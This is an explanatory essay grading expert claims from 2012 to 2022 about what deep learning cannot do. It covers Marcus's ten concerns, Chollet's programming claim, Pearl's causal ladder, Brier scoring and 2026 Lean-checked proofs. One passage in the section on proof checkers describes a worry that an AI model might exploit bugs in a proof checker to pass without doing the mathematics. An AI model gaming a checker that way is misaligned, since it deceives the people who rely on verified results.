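# How Expert Claims About the Limits of Deep Learning, 2012 to 2022, Have Held Up

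## What was predicted, and how a claim about limits can be scored

Deep learning is an artificial intelligence method in which engineers train many-layered neural networks end to end by adjusting their weights to reduce error on data. It became the dominant method in image recognition soon after 2012, then in speech recognition and translation, and since 2020 it has produced the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Between 2012 and 2022, many prominent researchers made public claims about what deep learning could not do. Some named a task that the networks of the day failed, some named a year, and a few said never. By December 2026, enough has happened to check many of these claims, if we know exactly what each one ruled out.

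A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In *Deep Learning*, a critique of the method, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) explains training with the example of handwritten digits. The network takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a label, such as 2 or 3. At first most of the labels are wrong. An algorithm called back-propagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes over many examples, the network labels most digits correctly, including digits that were not in its training data. Nobody writes rules for what a 2 looks like. A symbolic system, by contrast, applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, and a person can read the rules. Much of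 the doubt about deep learning concerns generalization, meaning good performance on cases that differ from the training data, because without readable rules it is hard to know in advance which of those cases a network will handle well.

### From ImageNet to agents

Neural networks were decades old by 2012, and most computer vision researchers had set them aside until a competition changed their minds. The competition used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images released in 2009. ImageNet drew little attention in its first years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Each year from 2010, teams entered programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. A program could offer five labels per photograph, and it made an error only if none was right.

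Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet challenge in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and the best error rate was 25.8%. The only team to enter one in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, got the error down to 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. (The often-quoted figure of 15.3% comes from entries they trained on additional images.) The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes 2012 as a turning point, and the entry lists support this. Most teams used deep networks in 2013 and almost all did in 2014, and the winning error fell to 11.7% and then 6.7%.

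The Toronto network had 60 million weights and had learned from roughly a million labelled pictures. Its success at vision started an argument about whether more weights and more data would also be enough for language or reasoning. Before the end of 2012, deep learning had made the front page of *The New York Times*, and Marcus had replied in *The New Yorker* that it was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines" and had no good way to represent causes or perform logical inferences. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. In December 2017 François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a widely used neural network library, said that for vision and speech the field had entered "diminishing returns territory".

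In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the Toronto network had. It was the best-known product so far of scaling, which means improving a model with more data, computation and weights without changing the basic method. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained further to follow instructions. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents. Given a goal, they write and run code, operate other software and check their results over many steps, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

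Most of the claims from these years were made by people looking at image classifiers and game-playing systems. In 2018, Marcus described deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. He mentioned models that generate new material only in a footnote, as less popular and outside his scope. Whether a language model from 2024 can refute a claim from 2018 therefore depends on whether the claim was about deep learning in general or about the networks its author was considering.

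### Four claims that sound alike

"Deep learning cannot do this" can mean at least four things. A never claim is that deep learning can never do the task, at any scale. A scaling claim is that more data, computation and weights will not be enough, though deep learning may succeed if researchers add something else. A dated claim is that deep learning will not succeed before a stated year. The most modest claim is that today's systems fail, which leaves open whether later ones will succeed.

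Suppose an expert wrote in 2018 that "Deep learning cannot solve a cryptic crossword". Suppose also that every network of 2018 failed at it, but a network succeeded in 2024 after its developers made it larger and changed how they trained it. Whether the claim was right depends on a few words in it.

| What the expert wrote in 2018 | Verdict in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will never solve a cryptic crossword. | Refuted | One success is enough. |
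| Scaling alone will not produce a network that solves one. | Held so far | The developers also changed the training. |
| No network will solve one before 2022. | Held so far | The first success came in 2024. |
| No network will solve one before 2030. | Refuted | The first success came six years too early. |
| Today's networks cannot solve one. | Cannot be scored | It was true in 2018 and predicted nothing. |

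The claim about scaling is the slipperiest of the set. Developers change many things at once, so a defender can nearly always point to some ingredient other than size, and an opponent can call the same ingredient a detail. (Had the developers also attached a dictionary program, there would be the further question of whether a hybrid system, a network joined to symbolic parts, still counts as deep learning.)

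Authors mix these claims within a single text. Marcus's paper lists ten problems, and nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so those nine describe the systems of 2018. His abstract makes the stronger claim that other techniques "must" supplement deep learning if the field is to reach artificial general intelligence, his term for machines with a human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. He also writes that commonsense problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for", which comes close to a never claim, although he adds "so far as I can tell" in the same sentence. Each claim needs its own verdict, because a score based only on the headings would make Marcus look much more cautious than one based only on the remark about common sense.

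### Which claims count

A claim belongs in the record if a named expert made it publicly between 2012 and 2022, it concerns what deep learning cannot do, and its original wording survives, including any hedges. Later paraphrases do not count, whether by opponents or by the expert who made the claim. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the psychological reason: people who know how things turned out misremember their own predictions, usually in their own favour.

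Even an honest author can miscopy an old prediction, and an error of one year can make a wrong prediction look right. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. One was that the first driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed pick-up points, would come no earlier than 2022. His 2026 reprint of the list, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gives the year as 2021.

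Armstrong and colleagues also report that experts' dates for human-level AI looked no different from anyone else's, which is a reason to doubt that the record should be restricted to experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The better reason for the restriction is that experts usually argue for their predictions, and we want to grade the arguments.

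Some claims have to be restated before anyone can test them. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of the philosopher John Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that machines cannot match minds because no formal system can prove a certain true sentence about itself. That conclusion puts no limit on what a machine can do. They suggest that the testable part is something like "self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". The restatement has to be fair, and they warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim while making one's own more modest.

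### The four verdicts

All verdicts are as of December 2026. A claim is *refuted* if a deep learning system has done what the claim ruled out, on the claim's own terms. It is *partly refuted* if it had several parts and only some were refuted, or if systems now do the thing in a weaker form than the author described. It has *held so far* if the thing has not happened, or if it happened only after the date the author gave. It *cannot be scored* if it predicted nothing, or if its key word, most often "understand", has no agreed test.

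People can also reinterpret terms that seem clear. Brooks once remarked on Twitter that people first went to the Moon without AI or machine learning. In a widely shared reply, someone pointed out that the spacecraft's trackers had used Kalman filtering, a statistical method for estimating position, and argued that this was machine learning. Brooks expected people to reinterpret his predictions in the same way, so he spelled out his definitions. In borderline cases, scorers should use the definition the author gave at the time.

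A claim that AI will never do something can be scored only as refuted or still standing. One working system refutes it, but a thousand failed systems leave open that the next one will work. The exceptions are claims backed by a law of nature. As Armstrong and colleagues note, conservation of energy is in effect a prediction that every perpetual motion machine anyone builds will fail. Critics of deep learning have sometimes cited theorems as if they had similar force, but these tend to prove less than they seem to. One shows that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance, which is compatible with a program that outperforms people in every circumstance people ever meet.

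"Held so far" covers very different cases. A claim that thousands of engineers have spent years trying to disprove deserves more credit than one that nobody has tested. Marcus gave a few examples of commonsense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and added that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to tackle them with deep learning. At the time, a claim that networks could not answer such questions would have held mostly because nobody had tested it.

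"No earlier than" claims have the opposite weakness of being too easy to satisfy. Under the rule Brooks set out in *predictions scorecard*, a prediction of "no earlier than 2019" counts as accurate if the event had not happened by the end of 2018, so an event that never happens satisfies every such prediction about it. Brooks now thinks the dates he gave in 2018 for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark both as "not wrong" because he framed them as "no earlier than". He took a risk when he added a closing date, predicting that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. The opening date looks safe, but he describes his hope of seeing the ban by the early 2030s as "in grave danger".

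Such claims can still be valuable, depending on what other people expected at the time. Saying "not yet" runs little risk of being wrong when nobody expects the thing for decades, but it is a real forecast when many people expect it next year. When Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, some readers took great offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

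### Calibration and the Brier score

Verdicts record who was right but not how sure each forecaster was. Confidence matters because a forecaster who was certain and wrong made a worse mistake than one who only leaned the wrong way. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predicted things happen. For example, about nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely will happen.

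The usual measure of a set of forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. In its common modern form it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

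The table shows how four forecasters would score on four invented predictions that deep learning will fail at some task by 2025. Three of the four predictions come true. Each forecaster gives a single confidence level to all four.

| Stated confidence | Squared gap, each of the three hits | Squared gap, the one miss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.23 |
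| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who was always certain was right three times out of four, yet scored no better than someone who answered 50% every time. Brier warned that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by writing only zeros and ones, without the skill to back them, "is fooling nobody but himself". The 75% forecast, which matches the true rate, has the best score in the table. A forecaster who could tell the tasks apart would do better still. For example, giving 90% to the three hits and 20% to the miss would score about 0.02.

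Almost none of the claims from 2012 to 2022 came with a probability, so most can't be given a Brier score. Turning their words into numbers afterwards doesn't work well. *Verbal probabilities*, a 2019 study, reviews evidence that people read a phrase like "very likely" as very different numbers, and that context shifts the reading further. Suppose an expert called a breakthrough "very unlikely" and it happened. The Brier score would be 0.90 if the phrase meant 5%, and 0.64 if it meant 20%. Marcus's statement that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" could mean almost anything from 30% to 80%.

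One rough comparison is to sort claims by the strength of their wording, from a flat "never" to "thus far", and see whether the flat ones proved wrong more often than the hedged ones. Even then the counts mislead, because groups of claims are related. Marcus traces many of his ten problems to the difficulty of generalizing beyond the space of training examples. If he is right, the ten are closer to one or two independent predictions, and they should prove right or wrong together.

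### The claims people remember

Another problem with any list of predictions is how its entries were selected. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), itself a very skeptical forecast, opens its discussion of forecasting with the experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of a plane that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." People repeat these stories because they are funny, and an expert who correctly said that something would not work leaves no such story to repeat.

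Selective retelling can greatly distort the record of skeptical claims. If 80 of 100 claims held and 20 failed, but people retold all the failures and only one in ten of the successes, a later reader would find 20 failures and 8 successes and conclude that skeptics are wrong about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Boldly worded claims are also more likely to become famous. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski as saying that the way to win a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". Such claims are the most likely to fail, so the best-known skeptics may not be representative of skeptics in general.

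Selective memory can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy rate of 86% for his predictions, but Luu checked the same predictions and put it at 7%. Skeptics were sometimes right too, and some of those cases are little known. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI research in 1965 with no background in the field, was far closer to the truth than the field's founders had been a decade earlier. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, notes that self-driving cars and household robots proved much harder to build than many people had expected.

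The remedy is to search as hard for claims that held up as for claims that failed, and ideally to score everything a person said. Someone writing as davegoldblatt tried this with Marcus's newsletter, using the AI models Claude and ChatGPT to extract and grade 2,218 testable claims from posts between 2022 and 2026. More were right than wrong, and the specific technical criticisms did best. Most of those claims were made after 2022, when the period covered here ends, and the tally counts a safe remark about a current model the same as a bold prediction. Still, the result is very different from what a handful of famous quotations would suggest.

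## The argument that neural networks cannot reason with abstract rules

The best-known argument for a limit on neural networks is older than deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that having one mental ability often means having related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by proposing that people build thoughts out of parts according to rules, so a person who has the parts and the rule can form either thought. Networks learn associations, and an association that covers one of the two sentences need not cover the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that someone might build a rule-following machine out of a network, as evolution perhaps did with the brain. In that case, they thought, the rules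 would explain the thinking and the network would be a detail of the hardware.

Marcus took up the argument in the 1990s and later turned it on deep learning. His version runs roughly like this:

1. People reason with rules that contain variables. Marcus's example is an invented word, "schmister", for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can apply it to any family.
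2. Neural networks learn statistical associations between inputs and outputs.
3. These associations work between the training examples and close to them, but break down further away.
4. Networks will therefore fail where a task needs the rule itself, as with nested sentences, conclusions that a text leaves unstated and new combinations of familiar parts.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that networks fail on inputs unlike their training examples, and Marcus had tested that claim in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, with one unit per digit, and showed them only even numbers. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they got every odd number wrong. Given 15, for example, they returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit was off in every training example, and the networks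 learned to keep it off. Adding more units or layers did not help.

In his 2012 *New Yorker* piece, Marcus predicted that deep learning would probably have trouble acquiring abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to". Five years later, he thought many of his concerns remained valid. But he wrote in 2018, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning," and compared it to a power screwdriver in a workshop that also needs hammers and wrenches. He wanted hybrid systems in which deep learning would handle perception and symbolic systems would handle "inference and abstraction".

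His March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", had a similar thesis. He wrote that deep learning was at its best "when all we need are rough-ready results" and would turn out to be only a small part of what trustworthy AI requires.

### The ten concerns of 2018

Nine of Marcus's ten headings contain "thus far", so strictly speaking they cannot be scored as forecasts. Later in the paper, though, he comes closer to making one. He considers networks that learn without human labels, for instance by watching a video and predicting the next frame. He writes that this would be useful but would not inherently solve his ten problems, and adds, "I see no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability." Language models learn in much the same way, but they predict words instead of frames. Each concern is therefore scored below as a forecast that the problem would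 persist in networks of this kind.

| Heading in the 2018 paper | Hedge, besides "thus far" | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deep learning thus far is data hungry" | "currently" | Partly refuted | Models can learn a new word from one definition, but only after training on enormous amounts of text. |
| "Deep learning thus far is shallow and has limited capacity for transfer" | "often" | Partly refuted | One model now handles many kinds of task. "Shallow" has no agreed test. |
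| "Deep learning thus far has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure" | "at least at present" | Refuted | Models write long programs with many levels of nesting, and the programs run. |
| "Deep learning thus far has struggled with open-ended inference" | "at present" | Refuted | Agents work out much that a request leaves unsaid, and models prove new theorems. |
| "Deep learning thus far is not sufficiently transparent" | how much it matters "remains unclear" | Held so far | Nobody can simply read a large model's reasons off its weights. |
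| "Deep learning thus far has not been well integrated with prior knowledge" | "not straightforward in general" | Partly refuted | Models use a great deal of prior knowledge, but they absorb it from text. Engineers do not build it in. |
| "Deep learning thus far cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation" | "inherently" | Partly refuted | Models answer many causal questions, though critics dispute what lies behind the answers. |
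| "Deep learning presumes a largely stable world, in ways that may be problematic" | "may be" (no "thus far") | Held so far | The most striking results come from fields with fixed rules. |
| Deep learning "works well as an approximation", but its answers "often cannot be fully trusted" | "often" | Held so far | Models still make mistakes that someone has to catch. |
| "Deep learning thus far is difficult to engineer with" | "as yet" | Partly refuted | Developers build large products on these models, but cannot guarantee how a model will behave on unfamiliar data. |

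The two concerns that proved entirely wrong are about what a network can work out, while those that held up are about whether people can understand a network's inner workings and rely on it when conditions change.

Marcus's claim that deep learning is data hungry has a mixed record because it combined two claims. He was right that deep learning needs a very large number of examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which would take a person more than a thousand years to read. But Marcus also wrote that deep learning lacked a way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition, as people do with "schmister". In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues (2020) tried something similar with GPT-3. They defined invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down really fast, and the model used them in sensible sentences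 without any change to its weights. The initial training turned out to be what required so much data, and after it a model could pick up some new things very quickly.

On hierarchy, Marcus complained that networks treat a sentence as a flat sequence of words and rely on stand-ins for its structure, such as a word's position, which he called "ultimately inadequate". Language models still take in text as a sequence, with information about position, but the way they process it has changed. In June 2017 researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network fetch information from any earlier point in the text and copy a word it finds there, whatever the word is, which is fairly close to what a variable does. Marcus's evidence came largely from older designs, including the recurrent networks that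 had failed Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's test of new word combinations.

The training data changed too. Marcus considered whether developers could get around the extrapolation problem by widening the range of examples, so that fewer cases fell outside it. He thought this "more useful in 2d vision than in language", but it worked best in language. When a network has been trained on a large part of the internet, few questions are as far outside its training data as odd numbers were for the networks of 1997.

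This also refutes Marcus's remark that commonsense problems lie outside deep learning's scope. One of his examples was whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, a question any current chatbot can answer.

### Chollet and the product description

Chollet made a bolder claim than any on Marcus's list. In *The limitations of deep learning*, published on the Keras blog in May 2017, he asked readers to imagine a collection of perhaps millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers had written for it. Even with all that data, he wrote, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the right codebase. More generally, he claimed that tasks requiring reasoning, such as programming and applying the scientific method, would stay beyond such models "no matter how much data you throw at them". He referred to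 "current" techniques in nearby sentences but did not limit this claim to them.

Chollet based his claim that no amount of data would be enough on how networks transform their inputs. A network turns its input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer moves the points a little, and together the layers carry every input to its output. Because training works by small adjustments, the whole transformation has to be smooth. Chollet compared it to uncrumpling a ball of paper one movement at a time. He argued that most computer programs do not correspond to any smooth transformation of practical size, and that even where one exists, the network may be unable to learn it. Learning it would also require examples that densely cover the whole space of inputs.

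He concluded that networks were capable only of "local generalization", to cases very close to past data. People were capable of "extreme generalization". To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, while engineers could work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts. (Chollet later designed a well-known test, ARC, around this distinction.)

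The claim about programming is refuted. Coding agents in 2026 take a description in ordinary English and write, run and correct the code, often even when the job would take a skilled programmer a day. Their software still has faults, and someone has to decide whether it is what the customer wanted, but the same is true of software written by human engineers. Agents do more than "simply read" the description, since they also test their work, but this is a weak defence of the claim. Chollet's reason for the limit was that networks could not represent or learn what programming requires, and a failed test only helps a system that can work out what to change.

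His description of a network was accurate for a single pass from input to output. But a language model makes one pass for each token, adding the token it chooses to the text and then running again on the longer text. Choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step, and the text serves as working memory, so thousands of passes can carry out a procedure that no single smooth transformation could. Even within one pass, a smooth function can be steep enough to behave almost like a switch. Developers also found ways to train models without a dense supply of examples from people, by letting a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check and reinforcing whatever led to success.

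Chollet deserves credit for proposing computer programs as the likely medium for abstract reasoning. He complained that even a sorting algorithm was tremendously difficult for a deep network to learn. A present-day model asked to sort a long list can write a sorting program and run it. Chollet seems to have expected that using programs this way would require researchers to move away from deep learning's input-to-output mappings, but deep networks learned to write the programs themselves.

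### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a strong test of the argument. A proof applies rules to variables that stand for infinitely many cases, one false step can invalidate it, and the training data doesn't contain the solution to an open problem.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that, as points are added to a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

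By July, someone working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, whenever a set of polynomials meets a simple condition, another set can undo its effect. The counterexample shows that this can fail in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. The model had to find the polynomials, but a short calculation is enough to confirm that they work.

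A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, a conjecture since 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it together with the company's model Claude. By Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting and found the right situation in which to try them on the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

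Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. An older argument by Stepanov proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. It depends on counting how many times over a function equals zero, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The proof imitates it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed that the chain's length be the square root of the length of the sum under study. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

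In December OpenAI released six papers by an internal model that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched point by point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously in both directions, but never smoothly in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one exotic sphere is enough to refute the conjecture.

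The Riemann proof combines familiar techniques in new ways, which proponents of the old argument said networks could not do. A defender of that argument might reply that the models were still interpolating, only in a very large space of known mathematics. But in March, before the proof existed, Tao said in an interview that Williams quotes that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If interpolation includes making such connections, then calling a model's work interpolation now tells us little about the model's limits.

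A better objection to the Riemann proof is that a professional mathematician chose the direction, which makes the proof weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided. This objection does not apply in the same way to the sphere papers, which OpenAI attributes to its model.

### What the proof checkers did

The proof checkers often mentioned alongside these results did not find the proofs. A proof checker is a symbolic system that provides certainty by testing whether each step of a finished proof, written in a formal language, follows by the rules. The most widely used is Lean, which is also a programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean users count a proof as valid only if the kernel, a small program at Lean's centre, accepts it.

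Alpöge and Claude's formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, so checking it was a large job. The MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 of its files compiled without an error and that the main theorems rest on only three standard axioms. A separately written checker accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour. A valid proof of the wrong statement would not have proved the hypothesis, so the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem was exactly the one experts had already written down and vetted (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

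One of the checkers comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Breitner built it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug to avoid doing the mathematics. He had not seen a model try this unless someone told it to.

The other results relied on Lean to different degrees. Nine people checked the Erdős disproof, and the Jacobian counterexample needs only a calculation to verify. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI put its September solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, fully into Lean. For the exotic spheres, the model gave two arguments, and Lean checked one. The other builds on a research program that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth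 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted and invited readers to set their own AIs to work on the missing Lean proof. The Lean theorem establishes that an exotic sphere exists, but according to GeekRadar, it does not cover the papers' further result that there are infinitely many.

Proof checkers have also made the opacity of neural networks less of a problem. Marcus worried in 2018 that people could not see how a network reached its answers, but conceded that this might not matter if systems were robust enough. When Lean has checked a proof, nobody has to trust the network or look inside it. The proof can still be very hard to understand. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.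 Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but are only starting to learn why. They may well find a much shorter argument, as Alpöge expects.

Mathematics has a clearer test of success than most fields. Its rules also never change, so it is an extreme case of the stable world in which Marcus expected deep learning to work best. Mowshowitz recounts a small example from November of a model doing worse after the world had changed. Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05%, and did not account for the possibility that the question had come up because the proof already existed. Human forecasters had missed it too, so this is mild evidence at most. Williams raises the broader possibility that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

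### Who gets the credit?

AI systems in 2026 rarely consist of a neural network alone. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code combine a language model with ordinary software that searches files and runs commands, and mathematicians use Lean to verify what models produce. These combinations are hybrid systems, which raises the question of whether Marcus was right.

Marcus thinks the field has been moving toward his position for some time. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he graded about twenty statements from his 2022 essay. His evidence included retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to a language model's input. He described this as importing symbolic techniques, "as I urged". He also cited AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry in which a language model suggests extra points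 and lines to draw and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them.

In July 2025 the company Harmonic reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with another such system, which worked through Lean, and ByteDance reached silver, according to the Lean project's timeline. The Riemann proof is probably the best argument for Marcus's side, because without a symbolic checker nobody could have known within two days that 17 million lines written largely by a language model contained no mistake.

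The usual reply is that a network using external symbols is still a network, just as a mathematician who uses a pencil and a computer is still the one doing the mathematics. More importantly, a model has to handle variables and nested structure correctly to write a program or a formal proof. If it could not follow abstract rules, Lean would reject its proofs, and having access to Lean would not make up for that inability.

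The division of labour also differs from the one Marcus proposed. He wanted networks to handle perception and symbolic systems to handle inference and abstraction. In the Riemann proof, Claude did much of the abstract work, and the symbolic system checked it. AlphaGeometry is closer to Marcus's design because its symbolic engine carries out the deductions, but its network still supplies the inventive step.

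Reinforcement learning and search are harder to claim for the hybrid side, because in 2018 Marcus counted systems that used them as deep learning. His main evidence that deep learning was shallow came from Atari-playing networks trained by reinforcement learning, and he reported that one of them failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle slightly. He also listed Go among deep learning's natural successes, although DeepMind's Go program combined its networks with a search through possible moves. Reinforcement learning should therefore also count as deep learning when it succeeds at mathematics.

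The 2025 olympiad was a rough test of how well models do without symbolic parts. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal scores that year, and both companies said their models had written the proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. Human graders marked the results. At that level of difficulty, then, a proof checker was helpful but not necessary.

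Fodor and Pylyshyn left their supporters one more possible reply, which is that a network that proves theorems has in effect built a symbolic system inside itself. If so, thinking does require rules over variables, as they said. This may be true, and researchers who study the inside of networks may one day be able to tell. But the reply defends their theory of thought by giving up the claim that networks cannot reason with abstract rules, since it concedes that ordinary training can produce those rules.

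The claim that deep learning cannot reason with abstract rules is refuted. The claim that scaling alone would not be enough has held so far, because developers also changed how they train models and gave the models tools. The claim that deep learning must be supplemented has also held so far, if a code runner or a proof checker counts as a supplement. That version of the claim is much less interesting than it was in 2018, when the question was whether networks could do the reasoning at all.

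Marcus judged his 2022 essay more favourably. In 2024 he called it "right on the money" and marked none of its statements wrong, though several were still open. Many of the statements described the systems of the day, such as the remark that they often made stupid errors, and statements of that kind are easy to keep marking as true. The statement that deep learning is at its best when perfect results are optional looked reasonable then, but it is hard to reconcile with a proof that would have failed at a single bad step. His summary was that "LLMs on their own are not the answer to AGI". Hardly anyone now uses a language model on its own for difficult work, so that sentence could stay true however capable these systems become.

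## The argument that text and correlation cannot give meaning or causal knowledge

Marcus and Chollet based their arguments on how networks compute. Others based theirs on the training data, arguing that if the data lack some kind of information, no network of any size can learn it from them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this argument about cause and effect in 2018, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made it about the meaning of words in 2020. Such an argument can be as secure as a mathematical proof, provided the data really do lack the information.

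### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for a method that lets machines reason with probabilities. He later decided that probabilities were not enough. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he called the achievements of deep learning "just curve fitting", though it impressed him that curve fitting had solved so many problems. (Marcus included a milder version of the complaint among his ten concerns.)

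Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which he also calls the rungs of a ladder:

- **Seeing.** What does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- **Doing.** If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- **Imagining.** My headache went away, but was it the aspirin that stopped it?

Answering a question requires information from the same rung or a higher one. Pearl put deep learning on the lowest rung, along with other methods that only look for patterns in recorded data.

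Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, show why the rungs differ with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Resistant patients always survive if they take the drug, and 70% of them survive without it. The other patients always die if they take the drug, and 30% of them survive without it. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest, so most of the people who get the drug are people it helps. For 10,000 patients, the numbers work out like this:

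| | Resistant | Not resistant | Total | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 2,150 | 750 | 2,900 | 2,150 | 74% |
| Did not take it | 350 | 6,750 | 7,100 | 2,270 | 32% |

If everyone took the drug, only the 2,500 resistant patients would survive, which is 25%. If nobody took it, 1,750 resistant patients and 2,250 others would survive, which is 40%. Giving everyone the drug would therefore lower the survival rate, though someone who saw only the records would think the drug more than doubles it.

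Pearl writes the observed rate as P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among people who took treatment x. He writes the effect of intervening as P(y | do(x)). If r stands for whether a patient is resistant, then in this example

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, r) × P(r | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, r) × P(r)

with each sum running over the resistant and the non-resistant. Only the last term differs. Of the people who took the drug, 74% are resistant, but only 25% of the whole population is. Statisticians call resistance a confounder, because it affects both who gets the drug and who survives.

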